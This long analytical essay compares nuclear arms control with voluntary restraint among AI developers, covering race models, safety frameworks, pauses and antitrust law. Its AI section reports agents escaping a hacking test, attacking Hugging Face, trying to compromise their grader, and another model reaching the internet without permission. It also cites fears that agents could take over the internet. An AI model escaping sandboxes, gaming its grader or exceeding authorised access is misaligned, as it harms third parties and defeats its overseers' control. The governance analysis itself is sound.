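India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on which equipment to control and the conditions for selling it. The group has no inspectors or courts of its own, and each government licenses its own exporters. Like Rönn's reputation mechanism, it relies on suppliers refusing to sell.

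Refusing to export nuclear technology has the same free-rider problem as an embargo, because the country that refuses loses the sale. Buyers can also look for less careful sellers. The engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan obtained parts for Pakistan's programme from companies in several countries, and his network then sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main condition, largely because the United States wanted closer relations with India. Export controls can delay a weapons programme and make it more expensive, but they don't stop a determined state with enough time.

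### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that the world might have ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, up from four. Today there are nine: Russia, the United States, France, Britain, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the warheads left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up.

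The comparison somewhat overstates the treaty's effect. Kennedy's figures were a warning about what could happen if diplomacy failed, not a careful estimate of what would happen without a treaty. Many countries that could have built a bomb were also protected by an alliance with the United States, which pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. As with the fisheries that adopted quotas, the countries that joined may have been those most willing to show restraint anyway. Still, inspections let neighbours see that restraint, which an alliance alone could not do.

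The bargain is now under strain. The treaty's members review it about every five years and can adopt a final document only by consensus. In May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row, having last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran. The text failed even though negotiators had removed the statement that Iran was violating its obligations, expressions of concern about North Korea's programme, and a direct call for American and Russian talks on new limits, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The treaty remains in force, but in November Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) still described divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation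 and peaceful uses.

### Force against Iran's programme

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Iranian nuclear sites almost every day before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount the agency uses as its yardstick for one bomb. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked again in a war that began on 28 February 2026.

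The IAEA has seen no sign that Iran is repairing the damaged sites, according to dpa-AFX's *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), so the attacks have probably set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium. But the agency has lost track of the uranium Iran had already enriched. The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites by November 2025. A year later they had access only to the Bushehr power station. Libanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were due there the next day. The attacks prevented the visit, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. Inspectors can no longer rule out that Iran is making a bomb, though none of this proves that it is.

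Supporters of the strikes can reply that inspectors watched Iran accumulate the uranium but could not stop it. In North Korea, too, detection had achieved little without an effective punishment. But force has made detection harder. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military attacks, and it refuses to resume normal monitoring under present conditions. The Baruch Plan ran into the same conflict, because information that reassures a rival can also help that rival choose targets. Other governments may now be more reluctant to show inspectors everything.

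### How two rivals checked each other

The NPT did not limit how many weapons the United States and the Soviet Union could build, so they negotiated their own limits. Their first agreement, in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites. But satellite images could not show how many warheads were inside a missile. Both countries fitted more warheads to each missile, and the arms race continued under the launcher limit. Texas had made a similar mistake when it set a quota for each oil well, which led producers to drill more wells.

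Later treaties limited warheads as well. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It counted every warhead on a deployed missile but counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Bombers are slower than missiles and do not normally carry nuclear weapons in peacetime, so negotiators worried about them less. The bomber rule helps explain why independent experts estimated that each side had about 1,700 deployed warheads while both claimed to be within the limit.

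Twice a year, each country gave the other a list of its missiles and bombers, including their locations and serial numbers, and reported changes in between. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, the hosts said how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted the objects on its front end. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design.

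Inspectors who check a few missiles at random are likely to miss a small violation of a warhead limit but catch one large enough to matter. Suppose a country secretly puts extra warheads on a fifth of its missiles, and inspectors choose ten missiles at random during a year. The chance that they miss all the altered ones is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so they have an 89% chance of catching the country. If it alters only one missile in 50, the chance of catching it falls to 18%.

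A modest chance of detection can be enough to remove the incentive to cheat. In the herder game, each side earned 10 if both showed restraint, and a lone grabber earned 11. Here, grabbing means building beyond the limit. If the other side discovers this early enough to build too, both earn 0. If the probability of such detection is q, cheating earns 11(1 − q) on average, which is less than the 10 from restraint when q is above 1/11, or about 9%. Above that level, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which neither country gains by building unless it expects the other to build.

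This depends on a secret lead being worth little. If it were worth 100 instead of 11, q would have to exceed 90%. A hundred hidden warheads make little difference against a rival with 1,550, but they could be decisive in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons. New START could therefore work with a few inspections a year, while the Acheson-Lilienthal experts thought an authority had to own the mines.

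### How much did the treaties reduce?

| Date | Nuclear warheads in the world |
|---|---|
| 1947 | Fewer than 20 |
| 1949 | More than 100 |
| 1959 | More than 10,000 |
| 1986 | About 70,000 |
| January 2025 | 12,241 |

The early figures come from Zaidi and Dafoe, the peak figure from the Federation of American Scientists, and the latest from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Russia and the United States still own about 90% of the total, which includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

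Treaties account for only part of the reduction. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of missiles. But in 1991, as the Cold War was ending, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, without a treaty or inspections. Better relations therefore produced some cuts directly and made the treaties easier to sign. The treaties probably did more to keep both sides informed and make the cuts harder to reverse.

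New START's inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). Russia also stopped exchanging data, although both sides said they still observed the treaty's limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and wanted a new one instead (Tandon, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*, 2026).

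Trump also wants to include China, which has at least 600 warheads and has been adding about 100 a year. China refuses to negotiate because its arsenal is much smaller. Russia responds that Britain and France should count too, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Three-way limits are difficult because the countries' demands can conflict. If the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on as many as the United States, both can be satisfied only if China has none.

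Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The United States and Russia each have about 4,000 usable warheads, more than twice as many as they deploy. Both could therefore load more onto existing missiles before building new ones, and neither has inspectors on the other's bases to detect this.

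### Deterrence without an authority

Under deterrence, a country refrains from attacking because it expects unbearable retaliation. Deterrence therefore requires a second-strike force, meaning weapons that can survive a surprise attack and be used to retaliate. Suppose a country has 400 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker aims two warheads at each silo, each with an 80% chance of destroying it. Then 4% of the silos, or 16 missiles, survive. The attacker has used 800 warheads and still faces those 16 missiles, along with any submarines it could not find.

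A country with such a force can wait during a crisis. Without one, it may fear losing its weapons unless it fires first, and its rival, knowing this, has the same reason to hurry. Missiles with many warheads make the problem worse, because in the example one missile carrying ten warheads could attack five silos. A defence that could shoot down the 16 surviving missiles would also weaken deterrence, which is why the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. At Reykjavik in 1986, Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over Reagan's missile-defence project, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*.

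The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that nuclear weapons made war between the states that had them so destructive that even an aggressive leader would avoid it. He thought the gradual spread of these weapons might therefore make the world safer. The record gives his argument some support. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for more than forty years without going to war directly, although comparable rivalries between great powers had often led to war before 1945. India and Pakistan did fight in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, but they kept the fighting limited.

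Deterrence may have prevented a war, but it has done much less to restrain the building of weapons. A secure second-strike capability should make further warheads almost worthless, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, yet the superpowers went on to build tens of thousands. They did so partly because each kept trying to threaten the other's forces and feared that its own might not survive, and partly because their armed services competed for money.

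### Near-accidents and survivorship

A false alarm, which could end cooperation among the herders, could start a war between nuclear powers. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American crews dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain, who had lost contact with Moscow, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of firing it. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the alert.

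In each of these cases, somebody hesitated before taking a catastrophic step. Defenders of deterrence can fairly credit it for the restraint of officers who knew what retaliation would mean. But Petrov had little time and incomplete information, and fear of retaliation cannot prevent a war that someone starts in the mistaken belief that it has already begun.

The long peace is also only weak evidence that the risk of nuclear war has been low. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 77 years ago. If the risk had been 1% in each of those years, the chance of avoiding nuclear war throughout would have been 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%, so even a dangerous system could easily have produced the same record. An annual risk of 5% is much harder to believe, since the chance of avoiding war would then have been only about 2%.

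Survivorship bias complicates this calculation. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, any historian alive today would find no such war in the record, however likely it had been. The record is therefore weak evidence about the risk of a war that leaves no survivors. It is better evidence about smaller nuclear wars, which people would have survived to record. Neither calculation shows whether deterrence prevented more deaths in conventional wars than it risked in a nuclear one.

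Fear of retaliation also doesn't fully explain why countries with nuclear weapons have held back from using them against countries without them. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to a "nuclear taboo", a widely shared belief that using the bomb is unacceptable. Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, hope to strengthen this belief by outlawing the weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty directly binds only countries that have no nuclear weapons.

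### Which tasks had a central authority?

| Arrangement | Sets the rule | Checks | Punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (never adopted) | International authority | International authority | UN, without a veto |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Member states | IAEA | Security Council, with a veto |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Supplier states | Each supplier | Suppliers, by refusing to sell |
| New START | United States and Russia | Each other | Each other, by abandoning the limits |
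| Deterrence | Nobody | Each state's own intelligence | Each state, by retaliating |

Governments gave an international body the job of checking compliance, mainly by countries that had promised not to build nuclear weapons, but never gave it the power to punish violations on its own. The UN Security Council can act when its five permanent members agree, as when it imposed sanctions on North Korea from 2006. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

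Iran's case has also exposed these divisions. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Before the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, addressed the council the following month, Russia and China voted against the meeting's agenda, Yeni Şafak reports. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so they could not block the agenda, but either could veto new sanctions.

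## AI companies: voluntary restraint among rivals

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile launchers by satellite. Companies that develop advanced AI have no comparable way to check on one another. Frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models, include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. All five have promised some restraint, and several security incidents in 2026 showed how effective those promises were.

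### A race in which safety costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and some maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

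A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the two teams. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own, and all n teams choose the same level of safety. If one team then lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains εes/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

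s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams were only half as hostile, they would choose full safety.

More surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know more about capabilities. The table applies the model's formulas to teams with e = 1 and μ = 2.

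| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, because the runner-up could then overtake it only by dropping all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. If the leader chose 0.5, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and it would take that risk because it prefers a small chance of success to none.

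Adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than haste. Only weak teams then take risks, and having more teams makes a weak winner less likely. With μ = 10, for example, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

The model has a single winner, one decision about safety and no way for teams to make agreements. It also leaves out accidents during the race that real developers can learn from. Its warning about information applies only to information about capabilities, so it doesn't show that companies would be worse off if they could see each other's precautions.

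### Safety frameworks and their exceptions

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework. Both set capability thresholds, such as the ability to seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards the company must have in place when a model reaches one. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not provide the safeguards in time. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, other developers, including Google and Meta, promised to publish similar frameworks.

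Under these frameworks, the company writes the rule, judges whether its own model has crossed the threshold and decides how to respond. It can also change the rule. Before laws such as California's SB 53, outsiders could do little except complain when a company broke its own framework.

Some frameworks also make a company's commitments depend partly on what its rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment, and would still keep its own safeguards "at a more protective level". Anthropic's policy had contained a similar exception since 2024.

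Conditional restraint, in which each party holds back only if the others do, can work for herders because they can see each other's animals. An AI company has to guess how careful its rival has been, and it has a commercial reason to underestimate that care. If several companies allow themselves to relax their standards when a rival is less careful, one careless release could lead all of them to do so.

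*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a more generous promise from OpenAI's charter. If a careful, well-intentioned project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it instead. However, OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful and whether it is close.

Anthropic weakened its pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. A developer that stops alone is in the same position as the herder who restrains himself alone in the herder game and ends up with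 −1.

This reasoning is hard to dismiss, but it leaves little of the original pledge. A promise to pause matters most in a close race, which is when the new policy lets Anthropic continue. In the race model with public capabilities, a leader that has promised nothing also takes more care when it is further ahead.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why Anthropic would recognise this in time, or why it would then stop.

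### The Hugging Face break-in and the first pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that about 1,200 AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, escaped the closed test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to compromise the system that was grading them. OpenAI said the models were extremely focused on solving the test and concluded that Hugging Face might have the answers, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

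OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, for models it planned to release, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which rewards shape a model's behaviour. Anthropic, whose models had caused less severe incidents, announced in August that it had stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

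In September another OpenAI model got around its restrictions and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI then stopped training and testing most of its capable models, which it said put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* The same month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

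OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint than a written promise, because the company gave up revenue from a model it had already developed. The decision was also partly self-interested, since customers are unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

In each case the company itself decided when to stop and what counted as safe enough to resume. By 1 December it was still unclear whether OpenAI's September pause had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. Yet Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* notes that OpenAI announced more powerful models in the months after the pause began.

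### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

In late July more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. Such tools would have to verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026).

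The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior researchers at Google and Meta. They disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The letter did not commit its signatories to any action, so there was no compliance to check.

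On 12 September Amodei went further and called for a slower pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which he feared could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also thought that agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, if they were more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

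1. Each frontier developer lets a team of outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to that of employees, to check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

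Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now thought one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators whether or not anyone else did. The evaluators can expose a broken promise, but the plan gives them no power to stop a training run.

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would host evaluators too. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reasonably does not count this as a full endorsement.

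President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not support one either. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models because consumers will never buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*.

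Zuckerberg's argument applies best to harm to customers. But the agents in OpenAI's test attacked another company, whose losses were an externality. Customers may also be unable to tell a safe model from a dangerous one before an accident.

Other critics questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure can start a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead gains if everyone slows down together, because its rivals have less chance to catch up. Amodei may still be right about the danger, but this is a reason to doubt that Anthropic should set the speed.

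### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, give an internal team the power to check this monitoring, work with an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

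The companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text published in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This promise directly addresses what happened at Hugging Face, but the signatories did not agree to limit the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

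The accord has no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore pass an audit after very different tests. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

The accord still has some value. It commits Meta and xAI to outside assessments, and its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. It also acknowledges that it may make sense to turn these measures into law later.

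### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposed limits

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Anthropic would wait longer if it was still dissatisfied in January. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

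Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued and would recover some of the lost time.

Anthropic is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety research. This gives people some time to study the new model before Anthropic uses it to help build the next one. The rule slows development only modestly, because Anthropic can keep using older models for the same research. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to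 wait 60 to 90 days.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also defends Anthropic's strategy of leading a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. According to thezvi, Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a faster race for capabilities as well as a race for better safety practices.

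Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. They wanted common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind. But they proposed no body to enforce the limits, according to Webtekno.

Measuring the thresholds would also be difficult. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Webtekno reports that Pachocki conceded that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as letting a model reason step by step before it answers. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model much more capable. Early arms treaties had a similar problem when they limited missile launchers but not the warheads on each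 missile.

### Did the companies show real restraint?

| Measure | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Mainly the company | Criticism, and penalties where a law applies |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nobody | Nothing, because it contains no commitments |
| Amodei's first step | Evaluators inside the company | The evaluators report it |
| Pauses and the 14-day wait | The company | Criticism, if anyone finds out |
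| White House accord | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | No legal penalty |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Not settled | Not settled |

The pauses count against the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which no company ever slows down alone. OpenAI gave up training time and a planned release. Anthropic announced its delay only 11 days after its shares began trading, when new investors might have preferred to hear about growth. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because, he said, American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of that lead.

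But the restraint was limited. The summer pauses lasted only weeks, and OpenAI's came after incidents that had already embarrassed it. The restraint also served the companies' own interests. OpenAI could hardly continue while its agents were attacking other companies, and Anthropic's delay helps it protect a valuable model from thieves. Companies will take precautions like these to protect themselves, but competition tends to remove those that mainly protect other people.

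The pauses also did not bind rivals. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Hassabis's endorsement of pacing therefore did not stop Google from releasing new models while its competitors held theirs back. This does not prove that Google was careless, since it may have tested the models thoroughly.

Both companies asked for common rules soon after trying voluntary restraint, which is perhaps the best evidence of what it can achieve. Amodei wants a law, while Altman and Brockman want shared standards. Some politicians consider even a legal speed limit too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

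### Why competition law may block an agreement

Anthropic can delay a model on its own without breaking competition law, but if it agrees with OpenAI and Google that all three will delay, they may violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat such an agreement as a pact to restrict output or slow innovation. The law may therefore punish companies for coordinating a delay, even though coordination would make the delay less expensive for each of them.

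The legal risk to the companies depends partly on what they agree to do. John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that they had made trouble for themselves by talking about a slowdown. He thinks they should have proposed joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is less worried. He argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and he thinks such agreements would be protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which permits restrictions needed for a legitimate joint project.

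Clubic also cites a European case in which carmakers legally worked together on technology to reduce emissions, but then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. By analogy, AI companies would run less legal risk by agreeing on a minimum standard that any of them may exceed than by agreeing not to exceed it.

The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research only partial protection from antitrust law, according to Holland & Knight. Amodei has therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to Miller. Altman said that companies need not wait for an exemption before working on safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He is right about evaluators and better security, which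 require no agreement with a competitor, but a joint limit on pace does require one.

Felstead argued in March 2026 that policymakers already had the tools to permit cooperation on safety (*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*), but warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated and verified pause (*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). These positions are compatible because companies can share test results without agreeing to hold back products.

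Opponents suspect the companies want a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being a duopoly that wanted a pretext for collusion. An exemption could also help established companies keep out newcomers.

The Texas oil quotas lend this suspicion some support, because they kept prices high in the name of conservation. An exemption for AI could guard against this by ending any limit on a company once it passes safety tests, and by forbidding companies to discuss prices or customers. The government would have to approve the tests, because otherwise the companies could make them last as long as they liked.

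AI developers would also need someone to enforce their agreement, as the Yates oil companies asked the state to do. A waiver would let the developers agree to slow down, but it would not by itself punish a company that broke the agreement or bind one that refused to sign.

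## Reputation and investor pressure: from climate finance to a proposed market for AI companies

An AI company that refuses to sign a safety agreement still has to buy chips, hire engineers and raise money. Rönn uses the term "governance node" for a supplier, investor or skilled worker whose refusal could stop a dangerous activity. For nuclear weapons, the node might be a uranium producer, and for engineered viruses, a maker of laboratory equipment. He wants these suppliers, investors and workers to turn away companies that endanger others, and he proposes a reputational market to help them identify those companies.

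Parts of this plan have precedents in climate policy. Agencies rated companies, banks promised to shift their loans away from emissions, and companies paid others to cut emissions for them.

### From values to a score

Rönn took the idea from the economist Robin Hanson, who suggested that people vote on what they want and let betting markets forecast how to get it. The reputational market would work in four steps:

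1. Participants answer a survey about what they value for its own sake, such as health or freedom, and propose ways to measure it.
2. Traders bet on how each organisation will affect these measures, and make money if they are right.
3. A formula weights the forecasts by how much participants care about each value, and adds them up into one score.
4. Anyone who does business with a badly scored organisation gets a worse score too.

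Rönn illustrates the arithmetic with an invented company, BigOil. If traders see an 80% chance that it will emit 0.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year and a 20% chance that it will emit 0.7 million, their forecast is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.3 million tonnes. They also expect its pollution to cost people 1,053 years of healthy life. The survey gives each million tonnes a weight of 0.05 and each thousand years a weight of 0.1, so the score is

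0.3 × 0.05 + 1.053 × 0.1 = 0.015 + 0.1053 = 0.1203.

Both terms are harms, so a higher score is worse. Rönn otherwise gives irresponsible companies low scores, so his formula needs a minus sign to be consistent. The score also grows with the size of the company. If two companies identical to BigOil merged and changed nothing else, the new company would score 0.2406, so anyone comparing how carefully companies behave would first have to divide each score by the company's output.

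The weights depend on who answers the survey. Rönn cites a poll of more than 2,100 people by Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking. In it, 37% rated personal agency as very important, but only 19% gave high importance to reducing suffering around the world. A score based on such answers might give little weight to harm to strangers, which is the externality the score is supposed to correct.

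### From the AI company to the pension funds

Rönn illustrates the pressure with an invented developer, Irresponsible AI. Its score falls when traders come to think that its model may help terrorists. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips, then has to worry about its own score. If TSMC keeps supplying the developer, it could lose access to the machines it needs from ASML, a Dutch company, which worries that pension funds will stop financing its research if it keeps selling to TSMC. TSMC therefore drops Irresponsible AI, which has to become more responsible or lose out to rivals that can still get chips.

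Each company in this chain cares about its score only because the next one does. Rönn's remedy is less decentralised than it first appears, because he concedes that the chain needs a central node with enough influence to make the others care. He suggests pension funds, which manage $51 trillion in the richer countries of the OECD alone.

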